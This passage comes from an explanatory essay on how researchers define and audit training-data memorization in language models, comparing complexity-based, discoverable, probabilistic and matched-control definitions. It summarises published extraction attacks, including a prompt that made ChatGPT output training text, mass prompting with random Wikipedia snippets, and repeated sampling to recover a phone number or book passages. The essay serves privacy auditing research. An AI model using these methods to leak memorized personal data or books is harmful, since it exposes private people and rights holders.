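Another option is to consider only programs that print the text within a set number of steps. This time-bounded complexity is computable, because we can run every shorter program for that many steps and then stop it. But the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so the search soon becomes infeasible. Soviet researchers were already studying this problem in the 1960s as one that might be solvable only by brute force.

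A faster method probably doesn't exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that time-bounded complexity is "mildly hard-on-average" to compute if and only if one-way functions exist. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm gets the exact complexity wrong for a share of strings that shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of their length. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible only if such functions exist.

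An auditor could tolerate small errors, but approximation faces the same obstacle. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) combines two earlier theorems to show that one-way functions exist if and only if an efficient program can generate some source of strings that are hard, on average, to compress to almost their shortest length. Neither theorem shows that ordinary prose is such a source.

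### A text that may or may not be random

Cohen and colleagues' Lemma E.11 describes a case in which nobody can efficiently check an extraction, even given the text, the model and the program. It relies on a pseudorandom generator, which efficiently expands a short random seed into a much longer string. No efficient test can tell this string from random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

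The lemma uses a generator that turns d bits into d⁴ bits. With d = 100, the construction has three steps.

1. Toss a coin. On heads, let x be 100,000,000 random bits. On tails, choose a random 100-bit seed and let x be the 100,000,000 bits that the generator makes from it.
2. Divide x between the "model" y and the program A, as in the earlier example of a random string. Here A supplies the last 10,000 bits and y holds the rest.
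3. Show A, x and y to the checker, but not the coin or the seed.

In both cases, A(y) = x. The table leaves out small fixed amounts of code, including the code for the generator, which the lemma treats as a built-in command of the programming language.

| | Random text | Text made from a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the extraction program | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Shortest program without the model | about 100,000,000 bits | at most 100 bits |
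| Quality | 0.9999 | −99 or lower |

The program extracts almost perfectly in the first case and fails completely in the second, but no efficient checker can do noticeably better than guessing which case it has. Because A and y are two pieces of x, an efficient checker that could tell the cases apart could also tell the generator's output from random bits, and by assumption no efficient test can do that.

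The lemma concerns what happens as d grows, so it guarantees nothing about d = 100 in particular. A checker could try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, but at a billion billion seeds per second this would take about 40,000 years. Cohen and colleagues also sketch a version of the construction for approximate copies and lists of guesses, so a more permissive extraction relation doesn't avoid the problem.

The lemma shows that no efficient procedure can certify every valid extraction and reject every invalid one. An invalid claim can still be refuted, because anyone who knows the seed can publish a program of little more than 100 bits that prints x, and everyone else can run it. A claim of extraction is therefore provisional, since someone may later publish such a program.

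An auditor can also use knowledge of where a text came from. If someone produced a key by tossing coins, its complexity is almost certainly close to its length, so the auditor doesn't need a compressor. For a novel or a contact record, there is no reason to suspect a hidden seed, so the length of the shortest program that several good compressors can find is a reasonable estimate.

Text produced by software is a more realistic problem. Websites commonly create "random" identifiers with pseudorandom generators, so a list of a million identifiers from one server might have a complexity of only a few hundred bits plus the generator's code. If a model reproduced the whole list, the true quality of the extraction could be close to zero or negative, even though an attacker without the seed would have learned a million identifiers from the model.

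The same objection applies to the lemma. Cohen and colleagues say the seeded case is "clearly not an extraction", but that model contains 99.99 per cent of the text verbatim. A definition based on the shortest program that anyone could feasibly find would count both cases as extraction. It would also make the result depend on the state of cryptography and on who is searching for the program.

### A model that has only learned English

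Even if auditors could measure complexity exactly, they would face a second difficulty, because a language model is itself a very good compressor, even of texts it was not trained on.

To compress a text with a model, a program goes through it token by token and asks the model for the probability of each. A method called arithmetic coding then stores a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token that the model considers 50 per cent likely costs one bit and a near-certain one costs almost nothing. The total is about

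−log₂ P(x)

bits, where P(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A second program with the same model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly.

In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B to compress 100,000 tokens of a book that Project Gutenberg had released in May 2023, after the model came out. They first reduced the text to lower-case letters and spaces. It compressed to 2.8 bits per character with zlib and 0.8426 with the model.

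At those rates, a new novel of 500,000 characters would take 1,400,000 bits with zlib and about 421,000 with the model. An attacker can write an extraction program that contains the 421,000 bits and uses the model to unpack them. If the zlib figure stands in for the novel's complexity, the program's quality is

1 − 421,000 / 1,400,000 ≈ 0.70,

and the model appears to hold 979,000 bits of information about a novel that it has never seen.

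This is partly because zlib is a weak compressor. Valmeekam and colleagues cite 1.2 bits per character for paq8h, a much stronger compressor, on a large sample of Wikipedia. At that rate the novel would compress to 600,000 bits and the quality would fall to 0.30, which is still well above zero.

Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books, so LLaMA's training data might have included the text from another source. But models compress text just as well when it is certainly new. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* tests models on material collected only a week or two after it appeared online. Google's Gemma 4 31B compresses new fan fiction to 9.13 per cent of its original size and new BBC reports to 7.53 per cent, or about 0.73 and 0.60 bits per character.

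One might try to solve the problem by setting a threshold above what general skill can achieve. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) found a wide gap in compression between famous books and new ones. Their program stores only the tokens that Llama 3 8B fails to predict, along with counts of the correct predictions between them. The table gives the factor by which each method shrank the text, and the quality that results from using gzip, a close relative of zlib, to estimate complexity.

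| Text | gzip | Llamazip | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 2.78 | 40.32 | 0.93 |
| *Frankenstein* | 2.64 | 27.10 | 0.90 |
| Text written by another language model | 3.43 | 6.60 | 0.48 |
| Academic book published after Llama 3 | 2.85 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| Fan novel published after Llama 3 | 2.80 | 3.77 | 0.26 |

The two classics, which were probably in the training data many times, score clearly higher than the new books. gzip compresses them no better than the new books, so simplicity can't explain their higher scores. Neither the new human prose nor the text written by another language model (Mistral 7B) was in Llama 3's training data, but the Mistral text scores well above the human prose because machine-written text is more predictable.

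The right threshold depends on the kind of text, the compressor and how the program uses the model. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the classics from everything else in this table. With arithmetic coding, which makes better use of a model than Llamazip does, the quality score for unseen fan fiction rises to about 0.74 if gzip again shrinks the text by a factor of 2.8. Replacing gzip with the compressor Brotli lowers the fan novel's score from 0.26 to 0.09.

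### Subtracting what another model can predict

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues propose a way to separate unintended memorization, which is what a model knows about a particular dataset, from generalization, which is what it knows about the process that generates such data. One of their examples is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic could produce the answer without having memorized it.

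Their definition adds a reference model r, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. The unintended memorization of x in the model y is

U(x) = K(x | r) − K(x | r, y).

U(x) is how much y shortens the description of x for someone who already has the reference model. Generalization is the rest of the information that y holds about x, namely K(x) − K(x | y) − U(x).

These complexities are uncomputable too, so Morris and colleagues estimate them from probabilities. With only the reference model, x takes about −log₂ P_r(x) bits. With both models, they use whichever gives x the higher probability. The difference is

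U(x) ≈ max(0, log₂ P_y(x) − log₂ P_r(x)).

If the reference model predicts the unseen novel as well as LLaMA does, U(x) is zero and all 979,000 bits count as generalization. If a model gives a text 2⁵⁰ times the probability that the reference model does, the model has memorized 50 bits of the text.

Both code lengths are upper bounds on the true complexities, so the difference between them can be higher or lower than the true difference. The estimate of U(x) is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, unless the first term is already known.

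### Random strings and the capacity of a model

The first term is known for random strings. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Such data contains nothing general to learn, and the reference model is the uniform distribution, so any reduction in code length after training must be memorization.

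Morris and colleagues trained small models with GPT-2's architecture, from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on datasets of different sizes. Each model completely memorized the datasets that were small enough to fit within its capacity. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which they estimated at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 complete sequences.

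Models trained with 16-bit numbers had capacities from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter. Switching to 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues regard their measurements as lower limits because training may not find the best possible weights.

Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) compare the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate of 2 bits for invented biographies, which fell to 1 bit when the model saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. They argue that earlier studies understated how capacity grows because the models had too little training and tuning. In their own experiments,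 the number of random facts a one-layer model could memorize grew exponentially with its width.

That result challenges a fixed number of bits per parameter less than it seems to. The vocabulary in these experiments grew with the number of facts, and so did the model's table of numbers for each vocabulary item. Basareh and colleagues report this table separately from the parameters whose growth they measure. No model can hold more information than its whole file contains.

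We can infer little about any one text from a large model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could memorize only about 0.002 bits per token on average. But a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 252 billion bits, enough for about 600,000 novels at 421,000 bits each. Both calculations assume that the 3.6-bit figure, which was measured on tiny models, holds for models thousands of times larger.

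### The experiments on real text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, after carefully removing duplicates. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a passage and used greedy decoding to see whether it would produce the rest. With a very small training set, they could extract every training passage. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for 10,000 unseen passages.

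They conclude that, for a large enough training set without duplicates, generalization explains all successful extraction. They also argue that generating a text doesn't necessarily prove memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that it can, if unseen texts are used as a baseline for predictability. The experiment measures average rates in small models, and equal averages can't show how the model came to produce each particular passage. Real training sets also contain many duplicates, which make memorization much more likely.

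Memorization was very uneven. In a model with 20 million parameters, the passages with the rarest words tended to be the most memorized, and 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage from a single token.

### How the reference model changes the result

Morris and colleagues used two kinds of reference model for real text. One had the same number of parameters as the model under test but had trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, was whichever model compressed the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger.

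Memorization measured with the oracle first rose with the size of the training set, then fell as the small model's predictions became worse than the oracle's on average. The small model may still have memorized parts of individual passages. Suppose it saves 20 bits on a passage because it has memorized a name, but loses 30 bits because it predicts English less well than the oracle. The estimate is then zero despite the memorized name.

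A weak reference model causes the opposite error. On Uncheatable Eval, Llama 2 13B compresses new BBC reports to 8.048 per cent of their size, so a typical report of 5,000 characters takes 3,219 bits. The table shows how much of such a report Llama 2 would seem to have memorized, although Meta released the model years before the reports appeared.

| Reference model | Code length with the reference model | Apparent memorization by Llama 2 13B |
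|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,012 bits | 0 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,234 bits | 15 bits |
| SmolLM2 135M | 4,635 bits | 1,416 bits |

When the smallest model is the reference, ordinary skill in English looks like a large amount of memorized text. A reference model should therefore be about as good at English as the model under test.

The reference model's training data also matters. For their text experiments, Morris and colleagues chose a reference model trained on all the data of the model under test and much more. If both models have memorized a passage, the difference between them on that passage is small, so it counts as generalization.

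Comparing a model with a reference model could miss a serious leak of the private contact record. Encoding ten random digits takes about 33 bits with a reference model that has never seen them and almost none with a model that has memorized them, so the telephone number alone should produce a clear difference. That difference disappears if the reference model has also memorized the web page. It can also disappear if the model being tested recalls the record only after the text that precedes it on the page, unless the auditor gives both models that text.

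The definition handles the other unseen or trivial strings well. A made-up sentence scores near zero when the reference model is comparable, and prompting the model to repeat the sentence doesn't change the score because the estimate uses the sentence's probability without a prompt. "34" written 1,000 times also scores near zero, since any competent model soon predicts the pattern. Llama 2 should predict Jalen Brunson's remark no better than a reference model of similar skill.

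Wayne Gretzky's line also scores near zero, but in this case because almost any reference model trained on web pages will have seen it many times. A model that has memorized the exact wording therefore has no advantage over the reference. To detect the memorization, an auditor would need a reference model with the same general skill whose training data contained no copy of the quotation, and would probably have to train one specially.

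## Definitions that fix the prompt or limit what the attacker knows

The compression-ratio and Kolmogorov definitions let the attacker use any prompt but penalize longer prompts. Two other definitions restrict which prompts the attacker can use. Discoverable extraction allows only the words that precede the target string in the training data as the prompt. Extractable memorization allows any prompt that someone without access to the training data could construct.

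### Prompting with the text's own opening

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* calls a string x extractable with k tokens of context if some string p of k tokens meets two conditions:

1. The training data contain p followed directly by x.
2. The model outputs x when prompted with p under greedy decoding.

Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. Later papers call this discoverable extraction. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which presents an auditing toolkit from Meta, describes it as the most widely used measure of memorization. Testers usually take 100 tokens from a training document, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

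The definition still requires only that a suitable prompt exist, but the attacker can no longer choose from all possible prompts. If a text occurs on only one page, that page allows exactly one prompt of each length. The attacker cannot add "Repeat after me" to the prompt or hide the answer in it. Under this definition, almost no text counts as extracted from an untrained network, whereas every text does under the general definition.

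Even when the prompt must be the opening of the training document, it can already contain the target string. For example, an email thread may quote an earlier message in full. A model can then pass the test by copying from its prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain the string.

The definition also has two drawbacks. The tester must have the training text or a good substitute, such as a published copy of the same novel. And the test misses any leak that needs a different prompt, including a longer piece of the same document. In the 2022 experiments, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33 per cent of the sampled sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent when given 450. *Quantifying Memorization* calls this the "discoverability phenomenon". It makes text harder for attackers to extract, and a company could reduce the risk further by limiting the length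 of prompts. But auditors may also miss memorized text and pass a model because their prompts were too short.

Those percentages come from a sample that doesn't represent the whole training set. The researchers included many sequences that occurred hundreds of times, because a random sample would have contained almost none. They estimated that at least 1 per cent of the full set was memorized.

They also checked how many of the sequences any good model could complete. GPT-2, trained on a different collection of web text, completed about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the sequences. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. So training on the sequences explains most of GPT-Neo's successes, but completing a single text doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

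Using the opening of a text as the prompt suits models that generate text from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. For these models, the words after a gap are as natural a prompt as the words before it.

### Any prompt that an outsider could construct

Real attackers seldom have the training documents. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a training text x as extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set "can construct a prompt" that makes the model produce x. The definition is deliberately general so that it covers prompts unrelated to x. In the paper's best-known attack, such a prompt made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and output training text. *Extracting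 books from production language models* (2026) concludes from tests in 2025 that extraction remains a risk despite the safeguards on commercial systems.

This definition also depends on what a person knows, whereas the 2021 definition depended only on the string and the model. The phrase "can construct" also has two possible readings.

If they mean that an outsider could possibly write the prompt, the condition excludes nothing, because anyone could type any sequence of tokens by luck. The definition is then the 2021 definition restricted to members.

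Alternatively, the words might refer to how someone actually found the prompt. Then the same prompt, producing the same text from the same model, counts as extraction if a stranger wrote it but not if an employee copied it out of the training set. This is a sensible way to judge danger, because a leak matters more if strangers can cause it. But we can't use it to determine what the model contains, since the weights are the same in both cases.

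A third option is to fix a procedure for generating prompts before looking at the training data, and count only the text that procedure recovers. Nasr and colleagues did this when they prompted open models with hundreds of millions of random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Whether a string counts as extracted then depends on the string, the model and a stated procedure, and other researchers can repeat the test.

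The meaning of "without access" is also unclear. One of the training sets, the Pile, includes Wikipedia, so many of the snippets were training text, even though the attack never consulted the Pile. *Retracing the Past* (2025), which adopts the definition, words the condition as "no direct access". Anyone who can read the public web has indirect access to much of a typical model's training data.

Cooper and colleagues raise the more basic objection that repeat prompts still satisfy the definition. Because the definition covers only members of the training set, a sentence that the attacker has just made up no longer counts, but any training text that an outsider already knows does. For example, someone who owns a copy of *Harry Potter* can paste its first line into a chatbot and ask the model to repeat it, without seeing the dataset.

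To exclude repeat prompts, the definition would have to withhold the target string from the attacker instead of the dataset. But that would disqualify an author who has memorized her own book and tests a model with a prompt that doesn't supply the text. Prompting with five-token snippets from Wikipedia avoids the problem, as prompting with short prefixes did in 2021.

### Why researchers treat the two measures as bounds

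A tester who prompts a model with the real opening of a training text has more help than most attackers, so researchers treat the discoverable share as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. A successful attack gives a lower bound. In 2023, models could complete roughly 1 per cent of their training data when given the real openings, while the 2021 attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered about 0.00001 per cent of that model's training data.

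Either the real openings worked far better as prompts, or the attacks had recovered much more than anyone could check by hand. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues ran the old attack on nine models with public training sets and checked all the output by computer. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens and filtered out very regular strings, such as lists of numbers. They chose 50 because newly written news articles, apart from direct quotations, never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the training data.

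Each model generated a billion tokens, which contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training set. Comparing these counts with the 604 texts from GPT-2 is not quite fair, because the strings can overlap, and one memorized passage of 100 tokens may count as 51 strings. But the difference is so large that it must come mainly from how the outputs were checked.

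For GPT-Neo 6B, they could also compare the two measures on the same sequences, after generating several hundred billion tokens.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted by the attack | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered just over a third of the discoverable sequences. It also extracted 618 sequences (top right) that had failed the discoverable test, about a quarter of all those it extracted, so discoverable extraction is not a true upper bound. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the test missed these sequences because it used only greedy decoding.

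The lower bound depends on the attacker's effort. With few queries, Pythia 1.4B produced more distinct training text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but with enough queries GPT-Neo 6B produced more. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a dissertation that includes a version of this work, calls both bounds loose, whereas the original paper calls the discoverable measure "reasonably tight".

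### Allowing several attempts

Most people who use a chatbot get random sampling, not greedy decoding, and they can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, keep the text's own opening as the prompt but allow n independent samples. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if at least one of the n samples matches its continuation with probability p or more. (Here p is a probability, not a prompt.)

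Let g be the generation probability of the continuation. A single sample misses it with probability 1 − g, and all n samples miss it with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. The condition is therefore

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − g).

Suppose g = 0.01. For a 95 per cent chance of success, n must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the attacker needs 299 samples. A 50 per cent chance takes 69 samples, and a 10 per cent chance takes 11. With 100 samples, the expected number of successes is one, but the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

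A tester can apply the definition without drawing samples, by feeding the model the real text and multiplying together the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula against 1,000 actual samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed.

But the definition has to limit the number of samples. Plain sampling gives every possible continuation a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts every training text would count as extractable. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p. A developer might accept that a stock phrase comes out after a few attempts but not that a credit card number comes out after thousands, since a thief can check each candidate and needs only one success. A company could enforce a value of n by limiting how often each user may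 query the model.

### What the extra attempts reveal

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, using 50-token prompts and continuations. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the continuations from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 per cent from Pythia 12B. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and unlimited samples, the rates rose to maximums of 9.04 and 16.07 per cent. They could not reach 100 per cent because top-k sampling never produces a continuation that includes a token outside the 40 most likely at that point.

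With few attempts, the greedy rate can instead overstate extraction. Reaching that rate on Pythia 2.8B takes more than 17 samples per text if a text must have at least a 50 per cent chance of appearing, and more than 169 if the chance must be at least 99.9 per cent. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples.

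One of the paper's examples of a greedy failure is a Wikipedia article on the Polish village of Wygoda Sierakowska. Greedy decoding placed the village south-west of Sierakowice, but the article places it to the east. The rest of the continuation was correct until the last few words. Each sample had a 9.74 per cent chance of producing the true version, so under the new definition 30 samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of extracting it. But Wikipedia has many articles on Polish villages with almost the same wording. A model that had learned the pattern and picked one of eight compass directions at random would be right about one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence that the model had memorized the article.

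Hayes and colleagues recognised that with a large n, lucky guesses might count as extraction. They ran the same test on 10,000 emails that the model had not trained on, from a public dataset for testing spam filters. With 500,000 samples per text, the model had at least a 90 per cent chance of producing the continuation for 0.3 per cent of these emails, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails. This suggests that luck explains few of the Enron results, though mail collected for spam research may be harder or easier to predict than office correspondence.

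When Melis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia 12B and 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 4.5 per cent, compared with 3.07 per cent in the original paper. They note that the original paper doesn't fully describe how the emails were filtered, and that such details affect the results. In their sample, 6.8 per cent of the continuations had a generation probability above 0.01, so 299 attempts would give at least a 95 per cent chance of extracting any given one of them.

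The definition also has a version for near copies, which counts any continuation within a chosen distance of the original. There are usually far too many such continuations to add up their probabilities one by one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) searches for the most probable ones and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total.

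### Applying the definitions to the five strings

Both definitions apply only to members of the training set, so neither counts a sentence that the attacker has just made up or Jalen Brunson's 2026 remark. A repeat prompt makes the first line of *Harry Potter* extractable under Nasr and colleagues' wording, but the line passes the discoverable test only if the model produces it when prompted with the words that precede it in a training document.

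If a training page repeats "34" 1,000 times, both definitions count the repeated string as extracted, since both allow a few repetitions as the prompt. Nasr and colleagues' filter for regular strings would remove it, but the filter is not part of their definition.

The private contact record shows why it helps to allow several attempts. Suppose that, given the words preceding it on the web page, the model produces the correct ten-digit telephone number with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.02. Greedy decoding may miss the correct number, but 299 samples will probably include it. The 0.01 is lower than the probability for the direction of the Polish village, but it is much stronger evidence of memorization, because a random ten-digit guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. The tester needs the web page to run this test. Someone without the page might still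 get the record with another prompt, and the record would then be extractable under Nasr and colleagues' definition even if it failed the discoverable test.

Wayne Gretzky's line appears on many pages, so discoverable extraction allows many prompts, and only one has to work. Some of those pages must introduce the line with his name, a prompt that any outsider could also write. If a model has memorized the line, it should therefore count as extracted under both definitions. The usual experiments could still miss it, because they require a match of 50 tokens and the line has only 17. Lowering the requirement to 17 would let more texts pass without being memorized, because shorter continuations are easier to guess.

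## The matched-comparison definition: the text must score above texts the model never saw

Researchers can find out how easy a text is to guess by testing similar texts that the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 definition uses this comparison to set the threshold for memorization. A text counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than general predictability, as measured on the unseen texts, can explain. Earlier researchers mostly treated such comparisons as informal checks, if they ran them at all.

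### The five parts of an extraction procedure

Cooper and colleagues describe every attempt at extraction by prompting in terms of five parts:

1. The fixed model y.
2. A decoding rule, such as greedy decoding.
3. A prompt-selection rule, which assigns a finite set of prompts to each text. The set might contain only the 50 tokens that precede the text in its document, or all the prompts that an automated search tries.
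4. A score, which measures how readily the model produces the text after those prompts.
5. A verification rule, which turns the score into either a claim of memorization or no claim.

The score is usually the probability that the model generates the text, or that it generates any near copy of the text. If there are several prompts, the tester combines their scores, for instance by taking the highest.

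Discoverable extraction and the search for short prompts both fit this description, but they differ in the middle three parts. Only the verification rule is new. The description doesn't cover attacks that compute directly on the weights, such as reconstructing images from a classifier.

### The conformal test

The tester first collects N matched controls, w₁ to w_N. These are non-members of the same kind, source and length as the target string x. The tester runs the same procedure on all of them and calculates

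p-value(x) = (1 + number of controls with score(wᵢ) ≥ score(x)) / (N + 1).

Suppose four of 999 controls score at least as high as x. The p-value is then (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. This is low enough to claim that the model has memorized x if the tester decided in advance to accept a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but not if the tester chose 0.1 per cent.

The same rule works as a threshold. At 1 per cent with 999 controls, x must score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control.

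The calculation relies on exchangeability. Suppose that x is a non-member and was picked in the same way as the controls. Shuffling the 1,000 scores would then leave their joint distribution unchanged. Without ties, the score of x is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and its chance of being in the top ten is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. The formula counts every tie against x, so ties can only make false claims rarer. The argument works for any distribution of scores.

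With N controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), so 999 controls can't support a claim at a rate below 0.1 per cent, however high x scores.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can put the threshold too low. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1 per cent, the true false-positive rate lies between 0.032 and 0.205 per cent for 95 per cent of possible sets.

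### Why supplying the text doesn't help

With a repeat prompt, the prompt-selection rule pastes each control into its own prompt, as it does with x. OLMo 2 repeated 70.6 per cent of 3,000 unseen texts in the earlier experiment, so a training text it also repeated would have a p-value of about 0.71.

The same reasoning applies to constant-output programs. The rule "write the text into a program and run it" succeeds for every text, so all 999 controls tie with x and the p-value is 1,000/1,000 = 1.

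The tester must fix the whole procedure before seeing any scores, and the procedure must treat x exactly as it would treat a control. An attacker might break the second requirement by writing one program that always prints x and running it for x and every control. The program would succeed only for x, giving a p-value of 0.001. That p-value is not valid, because a program that contains x doesn't treat x like a control, so the ranks are no longer equally likely.

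This definition fixes the order of the quantifiers. In the general definition, the attacker could choose the program after the text, but here the rule must be chosen before the text. The rule can use the text to any extent, provided that it uses the controls in the same way. The tester doesn't need to limit the prompt's length or estimate the text's complexity. If an attacker removes the vowels from a paragraph and asks a chatbot to restore them, the chatbot will do equally well on new paragraphs, which raises the threshold.

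### Wikipedia passages of two lengths

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, which ends in December 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens from an entry, and the researchers checked whether the model produced the next 10 or the next 50.

With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the 10-token continuations from its training data. It also reproduced 1.84 per cent of the continuations from control texts it had never seen, about a quarter of the training-data rate. A researcher who tested only training data would have included these false positives in the reported figure. The comparison can't identify which of the matches were guesses.

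For 50-token continuations, the rate was 0.74 per cent for members, and the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent. A single matching control raised the false-positive rate above the minimum that 5,000 controls allow, and that control turned out to contain text from before 2024.

Generation probabilities allow a finer comparison because the tester can choose the false-positive rate. The table shows results for greedy decoding and for top-k sampling with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

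| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed at a rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that probability, minus 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Longer continuations give fewer exact matches but more evidence of memorization. Greedy decoding got a single next token right for 65 per cent of the members and 58 per cent of the controls. Many unseen 10-token continuations are predictable, so a training text stands out at that length only if the model is almost certain to produce it. Unseen 50-token continuations almost never have a substantial probability, so a training text can stand out with a probability of only one in 100,000.

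A few bad controls can hide most of the memorization that the test would otherwise detect. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and ten of these were among the highest-scoring. Removing the 12 raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token passages from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent at the strictest possible false-positive rate, 0.02 per cent. Such errors make the test too cautious, so they don't undermine its positive results.

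### A census of whole books

An author usually wants to know about one particular book, which isn't a random sample. For this case, Cooper and colleagues replace the conformal test with a census of the book, scoring every passage. As a control, they use a book the same author published after the model's training data ended.

They tested four such pairs on Llama 3.1 70B. They divided each book into heavily overlapping windows of 50 tokens, prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each window, and computed the window's generation probability. The highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the older one. The memorized share of the older book is the fraction of its characters in at least one window above the threshold.

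The threshold depends on a single window, so one famous quotation in the newer book could push it close to 1. The researchers therefore had Claude search for the sources of the highest-scoring windows, and a person checked each reused passage before removing it.

| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share above the threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
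| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none | effectively none |

These thresholds are less extreme than they look. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 per token. A typical unseen news passage of the same length would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, at the 3 bits per token estimated earlier.

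*Killer Instinct* was in the training data too, but only one of its windows passed. This suggests that the method doesn't simply favour older books over newer ones.

A census doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the overlapping windows aren't independent and a different control book might have contained a more predictable sentence. But for the first three books, the last column of the table shows that even a threshold 100,000 times higher would keep most of the memorized share.

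The shares also don't show where the model learned each passage. The researchers did not remove quotations from the older books, so a line that Dan Brown took from a well-known source can count toward the memorized share of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model could also have learned some of Brown's own sentences from web pages that quote them.

### Memorized but out of reach

The formula for repeated sampling gives about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of producing a passage whose probability is 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model may have memorized such a passage, but calling it extractable would be misleading.

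Cooper and colleagues therefore define extractable memorization with a query budget n and a tolerated chance of failure δ. A text x is extractably memorized if

1. its score is above the threshold set by the matched comparison, and
2. a fixed procedure produces it within n queries with probability at least 1 − δ.

A common phrase can easily meet the second condition but fail the first, while much of *The Da Vinci Code* meets the first but fails the second. For a 95 per cent chance of extracting a passage within 100,000 queries, the model must produce it with a probability of at least about 0.00003 per query. Only 12.3 per cent of the book is extractable verbatim by this standard, compared with the 68.5 per cent that the census counts as memorized. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7 per cent.

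The budget of 100,000 is only an example and applies to each passage separately. The prompts come from the book, so these figures don't show how much someone without a copy could recover.

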